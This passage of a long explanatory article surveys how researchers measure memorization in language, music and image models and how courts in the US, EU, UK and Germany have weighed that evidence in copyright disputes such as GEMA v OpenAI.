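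*On Memorization*, a post by Authors Alliance, which advocates for authors who favour broad access to their work, argues that a passage on its own does not compete with the book it comes from. It compares such passages to the snippets in Google Books, which a US appeals court accepted as fair use in 2015. The comparison works well for scattered sentences from a novel but less well for short pieces. A run of 460 consecutive words would be less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel, but it could be an entire news report, poem or song lyric.

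In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, a proposed submission in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, law professor Sag (2026) argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. Under that approach, an output that depends on a summary of every page would carry little weight, and much less than an article that appears in response to a reader's ordinary request.

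The extraction of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Llama 3.1 70B comes closer to substituting for the book, because the text came out in order and someone who had never owned a copy could have read it.

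## What the model would do without the work, and how much it can store

The most direct way to test whether a model has memorized a passage is to train the same model again without it. If the retrained model predicts the passage just as well, the original could have predicted it without storing it. But retraining is extremely expensive, and the result depends on exactly what the researchers leave out.

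### Training with and without a passage

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted Feldman's measure for labels to whole documents. The *counterfactual memorization* of a document $x$ is a model's expected performance on $x$ when trained with it, minus its expected performance when trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]$$

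Here $S$ is a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it, and $M$ is that model's performance on $x$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many such parts and training runs. The researchers measured performance as the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given all the real tokens before each one.

Suppose a news report has 200 tokens. Models trained on the report predict 130 of them correctly on average, or 65%, and models trained without it predict 70, or 35%. The report's score is 0.65 minus 0.35, or 0.30. For a web page built from a common template, models trained on the page might predict 90% of the tokens correctly and models trained without it 87%, for a score of only 0.03. The models predict the template page far better than the report, but very little of their accuracy on it depends on having seen that page.

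Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so two models can differ on a document for reasons unrelated to whether it was in their data. A single pair of models would give a very noisy score, and training a separate pair for every document would cost too much. For each of three datasets, the researchers instead trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of the other 300, so the researchers could score every document with the same 400 models.

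Most of the highest-scoring texts were unusual, such as tables, passages in capital letters and documents in several languages. One report in capitals scored 0.65. News stories about specific events came next, and an article about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. Template pages about stock options scored less than 0.04. Some very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them did not learn them well.

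Counterfactual scores fall and extraction rates rise when a text appears more often in the training data. Among about 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates. When they left out one copy, the others usually remained in the training data, so the model still learned the same words.

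A low counterfactual score could badly mislead a court when the training collection contains many copies of a work. If it contains fifty copies of a novel, removing one would change almost nothing, so that copy would score near zero even if the model could recite the whole book. To measure whether the weights retain the novel, a tester would have to remove every copy and every substantial quotation. A developer that reports a low counterfactual score should therefore say what it removed.

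The models in this experiment had about 112 million weights each, roughly 1/600 as many as Llama 3.1 70B. Only someone with the full training data and the original settings could retrain a large commercial model. Even then, each new run would cost about as much as the first, and a reliable score for a single passage would take many runs.

### Passages inserted at random

Wei and colleagues made this kind of comparison cheaper in October 2025 by planning it before training began. For *Hubble*, they trained models in pairs, a standard model on ordinary web text and a second on the same text with extra passages inserted, including extracts from books, Wikipedia articles about recent events, biographies and test questions. They randomly assigned each passage to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for the smaller sets of passages.

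The main models had 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set. Before inserting anything, the researchers removed 7,540 documents that matched the passages, so that the number of copies would be accurate. Passages inserted zero times serve as controls. The researchers chose them at random, so they do not differ systematically from the others in age, style or fame.

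The whole project used about 200,000 hours of computing on specialised processors. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so a single run with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would take about 260 times as much computation as the largest *Hubble* run.

The researchers compared several ways of detecting memorization. One was *loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens:

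$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\ln P(y_t\mid p,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Another was exact extraction. For Wikipedia passages and the model with 8 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, loss showed a statistically significant difference at 4 copies, but exact extraction showed none until 16. The researchers tested no numbers in between, so extraction might have begun to show a difference anywhere from 5 to 16 copies.

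Loss is more sensitive than extraction because it can detect improvements too small to make extraction possible. If training lowers the loss on a 50-token passage from 3.0 to 2.5, the probability of generating it rises by a factor of about 72 billion, but only from around $10^{-65}$ to around $10^{-54}$, so no one would ever see the passage in the model's output.

### How the choice of metric can change a legal conclusion

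If a newspaper's articles each appeared four times in the training data of a model that behaved like the one in this experiment, the newspaper's expert could correctly report significant evidence that the model had memorized them. The developer's expert could also correctly report that exact extraction found nothing. The first result would matter more under a rule against retaining the articles, and the second under a rule that depends on whether someone can extract them. Wei and colleagues caution that numerical measures are unlikely to be useful on their own in copyright debates.

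A significant difference between groups of passages is also weak evidence about any one of them. In a separate test on the model with 8 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens, the researchers used loss to tell inserted extracts of little-known books from extracts they had left out. An extract inserted four times had a lower loss than a left-out one only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 73% for 16 copies and 99.6% for 64. An expert might therefore show convincingly that a model had memorized something from a newspaper's archive but be unable to say which articles.

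The four-copy threshold does not hold generally. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than models trained on 100 billion, even with the same number of copies. By the end of training, the model with 1 billion weights also showed no sign of having memorized passages that the researchers inserted only during the first quarter. A developer can therefore copy and use a work without leaving a detectable trace of it in the final weights.

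*Hubble* also found that the smaller models memorized extracts from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and that the larger ones did only slightly better on the popular books. This is some evidence on a common objection to using a later book as a control, which is that online discussion of a famous book makes its text easier to predict. Fame may matter more in models trained on far more web text.

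### A cheaper test with random prompts

In February 2026, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh proposed a test that needs no second model, in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. The test keeps the passage the same and changes the prompt. If a model often produces "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by", this may be because the name is common. If it produces a phrase after one prompt but almost never after others, the researchers count this as evidence that it memorized the prompt and phrase together.

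The test first requires the probability of the continuation $s$ after its real prompt $p$ to be above a minimum, which was 1% for 4-token continuations and 0.01% for 50-token ones. It then compares that probability with the average probability of the same continuation after 5,000 prompts $q_i$ drawn at random from the training data:

$$\text{ratio}=\frac{P(s\mid p)}{\frac{1}{5000}\sum_{i=1}^{5000}P(s\mid q_i)}$$

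A ratio counts as memorization if it is above a cut-off, which the researchers set for each model at the average ratio for stock sentences such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon". A text mentioning "special prosecutor Leon Jaworski", a well-known figure from the Watergate scandal, had a ratio of 3. One that mentioned "misguided members of the Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

The researchers applied the test to Llama and OPT models with up to 13 billion weights. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that were probable enough after their real prompt failed the second part. Names of people and places only four tokens long failed most often. About 40% failed in a benchmark of 50-token continuations that each occur once in the training data.

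To check the ratio against counterfactual memorization, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text and retrained it 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which suggests they are related, but the ratio accounts for only about half of the variation in the counterfactual scores. The test also covered only 50 passages, all ending in names, which is a narrow basis for claims about books.

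The ratio can also be wrong in ways that random prompts do not reveal. If the prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 50, any good model will continue with 51, but it will almost never produce the same list after a random piece of web text. The ratio is then enormous even if the model has memorized nothing, an error that a matched comparison would catch. The ratio can instead be too low if a model has memorized a text so thoroughly that it sometimes produces it after unrelated prompts.

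The examples published with the test raise further doubts about using it in copyright cases. Among the 50-token continuations, a shop's refund terms had a high score of 4.59, while a story scene in which a woman applies for work on a ship had one of the lowest, at 1.48. A court would want a measure to separate standard wording from an author's own expression, but these scores rank the two in the wrong order.

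The scale of these scores is also puzzling. Taken literally, a score of 1.48 would mean that the model was nearly as likely to write Emma's scene after random text as after the lines that lead up to it, which is hard to believe. If the score is instead an average per token, the ratio for the whole continuation would be more than 300 million.

The researchers acknowledge that their cut-off does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate and that they have not adapted the test to chatbots. The test also requires a representative sample of the training data, which outsiders often lack. It is useful for screening out common names and phrases, but a high ratio does not show that a model memorized a passage, and a low ratio does not show that the passage is generic.

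### Measuring capacity with random text

Developers sometimes argue that a model is far too small to contain its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, tried to measure how much a model can hold. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell stored information from general knowledge of the language, so they trained models on random sequences of tokens. Because these sequences contain no patterns that would help a model predict them, any success in predicting them must come from storage.

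The unit of measurement is the *bit*, the information in one yes-or-no choice. If a model gives a sequence the probability $P$, a standard compression method can encode it in about $-\log_2 P$ bits with the help of the model. The researchers used a vocabulary of 2,048 equally likely tokens, so each token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of 50%, the sequence needs only 64 further bits, which means the model has stored the other 640. For $N$ sequences $x_i$ of $S$ tokens each and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the total is

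$$\text{stored bits}=N\,S\log_2 V+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 P(x_i)$$

The researchers trained each model on larger and larger sets of sequences. At first the models stored nearly everything, but eventually the amount they stored stopped rising. The researchers took the highest amount each model stored as its capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to around 36,000 complete sequences.

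The paper's headline estimate is about 3.6 bits per weight. Its detailed results average 3.51 bits for models that used 16 bits of computer memory per weight, and range from 2.86 to 3.94. Doubling the memory to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83. These are lower bounds, because a model trained with a better method might have stored more.

The estimate also varies between kinds of model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to another family of small models and found about 0.8 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that used a different method and estimated about 2 bits.

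### Seventy billion weights and fifteen trillion tokens

The following calculation applies the estimate of 3.6 bits to a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. It assumes four characters per token, one byte per character and a novel of 100,000 words, or about 135,000 tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the model | 70 billion × 3.6 bits | 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes |
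| Size of the training text | 15 trillion × 4 bytes | 60 terabytes |
| Capacity as a share of the text | 31.5 gigabytes ÷ 60 terabytes | About 0.05% |
| Capacity per training token | 252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion | About 0.017 bits |
| Size of one novel | 135,000 × 4 bytes | 0.54 megabytes |
| Novels that would fit | 31.5 gigabytes ÷ 0.54 megabytes | About 58,000 |

Morris and colleagues put the size of 15 trillion tokens at around 7 terabytes. That is less than half a byte per token, which would only be plausible for heavily compressed text. If the data were 7 terabytes, the model's capacity would be about 0.45% of it, still a very small share.

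The model therefore cannot contain anything close to a complete copy of its training data. But it does not have to divide its capacity evenly among the tokens, and one novel would take up only about 0.002% of it. At the lower estimate of 0.8 bits per weight, the model would still have room for about 13,000 novels. These figures treat the novels as uncompressed. A model trained on English can already predict many of the words, so it needs to store much less.

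Applying the capacity estimate to a model with 70 billion weights is a large extrapolation, because that model is 3,500 times larger than the biggest ones in the random-text experiments, which had about 20 million. Those models also had only random text to learn, while a commercial model uses its weights for grammar, facts and many other things. The estimate can rule out the claim that a model is too small to hold a particular book, but showing whether the model does hold it requires testing the model on that book.

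### From random strings to real text

For real text, Morris and colleagues count how many fewer bits a model needs to encode a passage than a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 150 bits and the tested model needs 20, they attribute the 130-bit difference to what they call *unintended memorization*. Their reference models had trained on a larger collection that included the smaller tested model's training data. A reference model could therefore have memorized the same passage, which would hide some of the memorization they wanted to measure.

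The researchers trained models on increasing amounts of web text, from which they had carefully removed duplicates. The models memorized individual passages until they approached their capacity. With still more data, the models memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. For the largest training sets, the researchers could extract training passages only about as often as passages they had kept out of training. They concluded that all the remaining extraction came from generalization. They also argued that a model's output does not necessarily prove memorization, because suitable prompts can make a model produce almost any string.

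Cooper and colleagues object that the held-back text may have contained near-duplicates of training passages. They also object that the conclusion is too strong, because a properly calibrated extraction method might tell the two kinds of text apart even if another method cannot. The experiment is good evidence about an average web page that appears once in a huge collection, but much weaker evidence about a popular novel, which may appear many times in whole or in part.

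### Definitions that disagree about the same passage

*Recollection-based* measures, such as the 50-token extraction test, check only whether a model can recall a text. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* compares them with counterfactual memorization and with a stricter alternative, *contextual memorization*, which counts only what a model recalls beyond the best it could have done by learning the language from other texts. The paper illustrates the idea with two people who learn a German paragraph by heart. One speaks German and can work out many of the words, while the other speaks only English and has to memorize nearly all of them.

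Contextual memorization differs from counterfactual memorization in when researchers compare the models. Suppose that, after five passes through the training data, a model trained with a passage has a loss of 1.2 on it, and one trained without it has a loss of 1.5. Under the counterfactual definition, the first model has begun to memorize the passage. But if the second model later reaches a loss of 1.1 by learning from other texts, the first has not yet memorized the passage under the contextual definition. The first model also hasn't memorized it under a recollection-based measure that requires a loss below 0.2.

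Whether a model counts as having memorized a passage can depend heavily on the comparison. Pythia, a model with 1 billion weights, perfectly reproduced a verse from the Acts of the Apostles about "a sound from heaven as of a rushing mighty wind." Retraining it without the verse would have been too expensive, so the researchers used OLMo, a model of similar size trained on a different collection, as a stand-in. OLMo also reproduced the verse perfectly, and the researchers concluded that Pythia had probably not memorized it in the contextual sense.

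That conclusion is doubtful. Both training collections almost certainly contained the Bible, so the more natural explanation is that both models memorized the verse. The table shows how the answer changes with the definition. The researchers measured the first and last results, and the other two are the results one would expect from retraining.

| Definition | What the tester compares | Has Pythia memorized the verse? |
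|---|---|---|
| Recollection-based | Its accuracy with a fixed cut-off | Yes |
| Counterfactual, one copy removed | Pythia with a version trained without that copy | Probably not, since other copies remain |
| Counterfactual, every copy and quotation removed | Pythia with a version that never saw the verse | Probably yes |
| Contextual, with OLMo as a stand-in | Pythia with OLMo | No, since OLMo did equally well |

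A larger check has the same problem. The researchers took 10,000 strings that Pythia could recall and found that OLMo predicted 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy and did at least as well as Pythia on 39%. Many of the strings they list are predictable, such as numbered lists and repeated phrases. Others are software licences and popular texts that both models could have memorized, so these percentages do not show how often recollection-based measures mistake predictability for memorization.

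A copyrighted novel that circulates widely online could produce the same disagreement as the verse. If the dispute is about whether a developer's use of one file affected the model, a model trained without only that file is a reasonable comparison. If it is about whether the weights contain the author's text, the comparison model must not have been trained on that text in any form. Another company's model is a poor substitute unless someone has checked its training data for the novel.

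## Copying that does not match word for word

Extraction tests compare sequences of tokens, while a court hearing a copyright claim compares works, so the two can reach opposite results for the same output.

### What courts compare

US copyright has long covered more than exact wording. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), the court explained that protection cannot be limited to the text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) describes the case as still universally followed. The modern test is *substantial similarity*, which depends on how much of the author's original expression the second work takes. Courts apply it in different ways. Lemley and Cooper note that the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states combines an objective comparison with the response of an ordinary observer.

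As *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) explains, the rightholder must also prove that the defendant had access to the original, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it. Two people who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's copyright.

Before comparing two works, a court sets aside whatever copyright does not protect. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) lists facts, ideas, names, short phrases and *scènes à faire*, the stock scenes that a genre more or less requires. If little original expression remains, protection is "thin" and only near-identical copying infringes. News reports and standard product photographs usually have thin protection. Novels have "thick" protection, which covers distinctive characters, relationships and narrative structure even when they are retold in new words. A rephrased news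 article is therefore unlikely to infringe, but a rephrased synopsis of a novel might.

EU law reaches a similar result by protecting whatever expresses the author's own intellectual creation. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) includes narrative voice, characters and plot structure among the elements that can qualify for protection. EU law also has exceptions for parody, pastiche and quotation, so even a close likeness can be lawful.

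### The case for separating memorization from copyright

Haviv and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Models memorize phone numbers, idioms and stock pictures, such as the generic mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts, and much of this material has little or no copyright protection. Image models can produce a recognizable Super Mario in poses that, as far as the researchers know, match no picture in the training data. Such an image could still infringe the rights in the character.

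They propose judging a model's outputs by the ordinary US test for infringement, which has three conditions:

1. The material is original expression that copyright protects.
2. The output copies it. This requires a fixed copy, access to the original and substantial similarity to its protected elements.
3. No exception applies, such as fair use.

To connect experiments to this test, they want researchers to determine whether an output is substantially similar to protected expression, whether the similarity is literal or non-literal, whether it persists across varied prompts, and whether similar output would arise without access to the original work.

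Haviv and colleagues also deny that extraction shows that a model's weights contain a copy. A PDF file counts as a copy of a book because standard software can open it without any information about the contents. An encrypted PDF whose key nobody holds contains just as much information, but arguably isn't a copy. In their view, extraction differs from opening a PDF because testers choose their prompts with the target in mind and often supply part of the work. They compare it to reconstructing a picture from a scan of someone's brain activity. The scan contains information about what the person saw, but the reconstruction software fills in much of the image from other pictures.

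### What memorization can still prove

Lemley and Cooper respond that the brain-scan comparison gets the causation backwards. The prompt affects whether a tester can observe memorized text, but training determined whether the text was there. A separate system produces the picture in a brain scan, whereas in an extraction test the model being tested generates the text, and a valid test rules out the prompt as the source of that text.

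The amount of text a user must supply helps decide between these positions. When Cooper and colleagues extracted the first *Harry Potter* novel from its opening words and chapter headings, their program didn't use the rest of the book, so it worked much like the PDF reader in the opposing argument. The objection is stronger for passages that the model produces only after a user supplies the exact fifty tokens that precede them and makes thousands of attempts.

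Memorization is also evidence on parts of the legal test that Haviv and colleagues themselves set out. Extracting a long, distinctive passage from a model supports a finding that the developer had access to the text. They also ask whether similar output would arise without access, which is close to what a matched comparison measures. Extraction can show that a likeness is not a coincidence, though not that the copied words are protected or that a fair use defense fails.

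It is less clear that their question about varied prompts belongs in the test. The answer helps estimate how often users will receive copied material, but a single output can infringe. Their analysis also focuses on US law and on outputs, so it does not settle how to apply a rule against keeping copies, such as the limit in the EU's text and data mining exception.

### Counting shared events and characters

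Many measures researchers use for copyright still count matching words. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for reducing copying, uses six measures of "copyright infringement", including the longest run of shared words and the overlap in three-word sequences. None of the six would detect a plot retold in new language.

*CopyBench* was an early attempt to measure that kind of copying. Chen and colleagues took 118 copyrighted novels that have CliffsNotes study guides and had GPT-4 extract about twenty significant events from each guide's plot summary. They gave each model they tested the beginning of a story based on one event and asked for an original story. Another model, Flan-T5-XL, then checked which of the book's events appeared in the result, and software searched for the characters' names, ignoring any names in the prompt. A story counted as copying if it contained more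 than five of the book's events or more than three of its characters.

For comparison, the researchers also ran a literal test on 16 books. Each model received 200 words and had to continue with something very close to the next 50. The table shows the share of outputs that Chen and colleagues counted as copying:

| Model | Near-exact text | Events | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
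| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

These models are old, but the results show that one kind of copying can fall while the other rises. GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than GPT-3.5 Turbo but more events and characters. The researchers also tried a filter that stops a model from completing any word sequence found in the protected texts. In Llama 3 70B, the filter cut near-exact copying from 10.5% to 0.6%, while event copying went from 6.9% to 7.2%. A developer could truthfully report almost no literal copying from a model that still copies events.

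The automatic checks agreed fairly well with human annotators, who read a sample of the stories and marked the events and characters they found. The software detected 87% of the events the annotators had marked, but 32% of the events it detected were ones they had not marked. It detected 95% of the characters they had marked, and only 7% of the characters it detected were ones they had not.

Agreement about whether an event appears does not show that copyright protects it. The event descriptions averaged fewer than ten words, and a description that short is often closer to an idea than to an author's expression. The character test counts names, which copyright does not protect on their own. A model could also have learned a plot from reviews or study guides. The researchers did not run the test on novels published after training to see how many events a model would match by chance. They say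 nobody should draw legal conclusions from the results.

### Using a language model as the judge

Scharrenberg and Sun built a more detailed measure, PSALM, in which a language model compares two texts using instructions based on EU copyright law. Six evaluators score writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, scene order and the fictional world. Four others look for parody, pastiche, quotation and stock elements. Each evaluator breaks its subject into smaller comparisons, weighs them and chooses one of five scores between 0 and 1. The researchers set the weights by judgement, giving a distinctive personality more weight than a generic role such as "mentor".

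The researchers tested PSALM on 50 pairs of texts built to have known levels of similarity, judging each pair five times. Every evaluator came within 0.1 of the intended score at least 92% of the time. This shows that the judge model follows its instructions, but the researchers did not compare its scores with lawyers' opinions or court decisions. They report that scores from an older tool, AIStorySimilarity, correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with human ratings of plot and character, but this tool measures resemblance regardless of what the law protects.

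The main experiment with PSALM does not show that it can detect copying that word matching misses. Scharrenberg and Sun trained a small Llama model on translated excerpts from Dutch literature published before 1900. For one set of English texts, average style similarity rose from 0.18 to 1.00 and content similarity from 0.21 to 0.99. But word overlap also rose, from 0.05 to 1.00, so the model was reproducing the excerpts almost exactly, and an exact copy has the same style and content as the original.

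When Scharrenberg and Sun later trained the model to forget some of the works, exact matches fell to zero, but style scores for those works stayed at about 0.25 to 0.35, above the starting level of 0.18 in English and 0.08 in Dutch. A few outputs still scored as very similar. It is unclear whether the remaining likeness matters in law, partly because copyright does not protect a general artistic style.

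Another way to separate wording from content is to test whether a model gives a higher probability to one of two sentences that mean the same thing. For *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues inserted one sentence from each pair of paraphrases into the training data and later compared the probabilities the models gave to both. Learning only the meaning would not particularly favor the inserted sentence, but the models began to favor it after as few as four copies. This is evidence that they stored something about the expression itself, though the test doesn't measure whether they would copy a plot.

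Paraphrase also makes copying harder to detect from inside a model. *ISACL* (2025) used a model's internal calculations to predict whether the model was about to leak protected text, and its predictions were less accurate for paraphrased copying than for literal copying.

### Melodies, recordings and the missing fifty tokens

A song can infringe by copying a melody, even if a different singer performs it on different instruments. Measuring this is easier if the software has the notes. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) turns each melody into a string of symbols and calculates

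$$\text{similarity}=1-\text{WER}(A,B)$$

The *word error rate* (WER) is the number of edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the reference string. If four symbols differ in a melody of forty, the WER is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.9. The software compares a generated song with every training song and keeps the highest similarity score. Moving a tune to another key could change most of the symbols, unless the software first puts both melodies in the same key.

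That method needs a single melodic line. *SSIMuse* (2025) compares all the notes directly, so it also works on chords and accompaniment. It detected both exact copies and copies at a different speed.

With recordings, the choice of measure can decide the result. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 994 instrumental parts from their own music generator. They used four programs to search the training data for similar parts. Each program flagged a match if it scored at least as high as the top 5% of parts generated from music the model had never seen. Three listeners then compared all 171 flagged parts with the training recordings and confirmed 32 as memorized.

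The researchers' own program, musicDNA, looks for versions of the same composition and flagged 29 of the 32. A similar program, CLEWS, flagged 22. CLAP, a general-purpose tool for comparing audio, flagged only one, because it responded mostly to the sound of the instruments. The researchers also tried two tests that match audio tokens, one of which found a single confirmed case and the other none. A company that used CLAP or a token test could have reported almost no memorization in the same outputs.

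These figures are not a neutral ranking. The listeners were among the paper's authors, and musicDNA helped to choose the parts they heard, so copies that all four programs missed do not count against it. In 31 of the 32 cases, the training data contained a second registration of the recording used as the prompt, so the generator may have just followed the prompt. Kim and colleagues found no case of a tune copied with different instruments, so they could not test the kind of copying that exact audio matching is most likely to miss.

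Such choices matter in court. In July 2026, a Munich court held that the music generator Suno had memorized and reproduced six protected works, though the judgment is not yet final. Yet few developers of music models measure memorization, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026).

Music and images have no equivalent of the 50-token convention because they lack a common unit that survives copying. A copied sentence keeps its words in order, and a long run of distinctive words is unlikely to match by chance. A new performance of a song changes the whole recording, and cropping or recolouring a photograph changes its pixels. Many music models use tokens, but each system encodes sound differently, and the same melody on another instrument can produce different tokens. Researchers therefore use similarity scores, and a cut-off for one score has no meaning for another.

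### Similar pictures

Image researchers often use two kinds of similarity score together. *RLCP* (2024), for example, combines CLIP, which compares what pictures show, with LPIPS, which compares how they look. Two independent photographs of the Eiffel Tower could get a high CLIP similarity score without any copying. A redrawn cartoon character could infringe even if LPIPS shows little resemblance to the original.

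*CopyJudge* (2025) follows the legal process more closely. AI models break each picture into elements such as composition and colour patterns, filter out the unprotected ones, and debate how similar the rest are. If the final score exceeds a threshold, the program classifies the picture as infringing. *AMCR* (2025) also defines infringement as a score above a threshold. But a court's comparison is partly subjective, and *JIGMARK* (2024) concludes that it is difficult to devise a measure that consistently predicts the outcome of a case.

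### Four outputs under both tests

In the following illustrative cases, the extraction test requires an exact match of 50 tokens, and the legal test is the three-condition US test that Haviv and colleagues describe.

| Output | Extraction test | Protected expression taken | Likely result in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of section 107 of the Copyright Act | Match | None | No infringement |
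| A chapter of *The Hunger Games*, retold in detail in new words | No match | Plot, characters and their interactions | Possible infringement |
| "I look forward to hearing from you soon" | Too short to test | None | No infringement |
| The first page of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Match | The author's wording | Infringement unless an exception applies |

A model that reproduces section 107 has very probably memorized it, because the text appears on thousands of web pages. This fails the first condition of the legal test, because federal statutes have no copyright in the United States. In the United Kingdom, Crown copyright covers Acts of Parliament, but the government licenses them for free reuse.

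The retold chapter produces no 50-token match, and allowing five edits per passage would not produce one. An event test like the one in *CopyBench* might detect the copying. A court would then have to decide how much of the chapter's detail the retelling keeps. Anyone may use the novel's premise, but a retelling with the same incidents, motives and conversations in the same order could be substantially similar to the chapter. The rightholder would need other evidence of access, such as the developer's training records, and the developer could still argue fair use.

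The stock sentence is too short for the standard test and too commonplace for copyright to protect, but under a five-word rule it would match any novel that contains it.

For the first page of *Harry Potter*, both tests give the same result. The wording is original, the match is word for word, and a match of that length is itself evidence of access. A page is a tiny part of the novel, but Lemley and Cooper note that copying even a small part can infringe if it contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. The developer's main defence would be fair use.

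The same extraction can have different legal results in different countries. Lemley and Cooper also generated hundreds of nearly exact pages of George Orwell's *1984* from its first sentence. Its copyright expired in the United Kingdom at the end of 2020 but lasts until the end of 2044 in the United States.

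## What courts have made of memorization evidence

A Munich court has twice treated a model's output as proof that its weights contain copies of protected works. A London court ruled that the weights of an image generator contained none, and two judges in San Francisco found training to be fair use without deciding the question. The laws differ, but so do the facts that each court needed and the evidence that the parties gave it:

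| Dispute | Factual question | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI (Munich, 2025) | Do the weights contain nine song lyrics? | Outputs from simple prompts, compared with the lyrics |
| GEMA v Suno (Munich, 2026) | Do the weights contain six compositions? | Outputs from short prompts, compared with the songs |
| Getty v Stability AI (London, 2025) | Did the weights ever contain Getty's photographs? | Technical evidence that the parties did not dispute |
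| Bartz v Anthropic (San Francisco, 2025) | Did copies reach users? | The authors did not allege it, and the judge assumed memorization |
| Kadrey v Meta (San Francisco, 2025) | How much of the authors' books could the model output? | Tests with prompts designed to bring out memorized text |
| Like Company v Google (EU Court of Justice, pending) | Did Google train on the publisher's articles? | An adviser to the court saw no evidence of it |

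### Whether memorized text in the weights is a copy

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it under US copyright law. They consider it irrelevant that nobody can point to the particular weights that hold a page of a novel, because the law has never required a copy to be readable by eye or stored in one place. They also reject the argument that a model contains only patterns, because a pattern can be general enough to describe English grammar or specific enough to determine every word on a page, and a model that stores a pattern that specific has stored the page. They leave open whether such a copy infringes, since the developer may have a defence such as fair use.

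If they are right, every copy of the weights is also a copy of the memorized works. A company that installs a model on a hundred servers makes a hundred copies of each memorized work, and a company that publishes the weights distributes a copy with each download.

The US Copyright Office took a similar view in May 2025, in a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. It reasoned that if a model can generate a close copy of a training text that was not in the prompt, the text must exist in some form in the weights. It saw a strong argument that copying such weights involves the reproduction right, but only for works from which the model has retained substantial protected expression. Courts may consider the Office's views but do not have to follow them.

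Some rightholders go further and describe training itself as compression, like turning a song into an MP3. At the May 2025 hearing in Bartz v Anthropic, a lawyer said the authors' expert believed that training compresses the expressive content of books into the model. On that view, training does not transform the books, which would weaken a fair use defence.

Sag's *The Fallacy of Compression* accepts that the term "compression" is technically accurate but considers it thoroughly misleading. An MP3 encoder discards the same categories of information from every song, following rules its designers chose in advance, and listeners treat the result as equivalent to the original. Memorization in a language model is uneven and incidental. Nobody can predict which works a model will retain word for word, so proof that it has memorized one book does not establish that it has memorized the others.

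The measurements support this objection. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized nearly all of *1984* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*, and no MP3 encoder treats two songs so differently. But Cooper and Grimmelmann do not need the compression argument, because their case considers each memorized work separately. A rightholder who can show that the weights contain a particular novel need not prove anything about the rest of the collection. In practice, Sag disagrees with them about what matters for fair use. He thinks it is memorized text that reaches the output of a product in actual use.

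### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German collecting society that manages rights for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 11 November 2025. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with simple requests, such as to reproduce the chorus of "Atemlos", and that the chatbot returned them, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes.

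The court compared these outputs with the original lyrics and concluded that the model had memorized the lyrics. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It did not need to know exactly which files OpenAI had used. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data, so the court only had to decide whether the model had retained them.

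OpenAI objected that ChatGPT merely strings together probable words and does not always give the same answer to the same prompt. The court rejected this objection, and the way sampling works supports its decision. A model with a 70% chance of reciting a chorus will fail three times in ten on average, but its successes still need an explanation, and memorization can be the reason one author's exact words are so probable.

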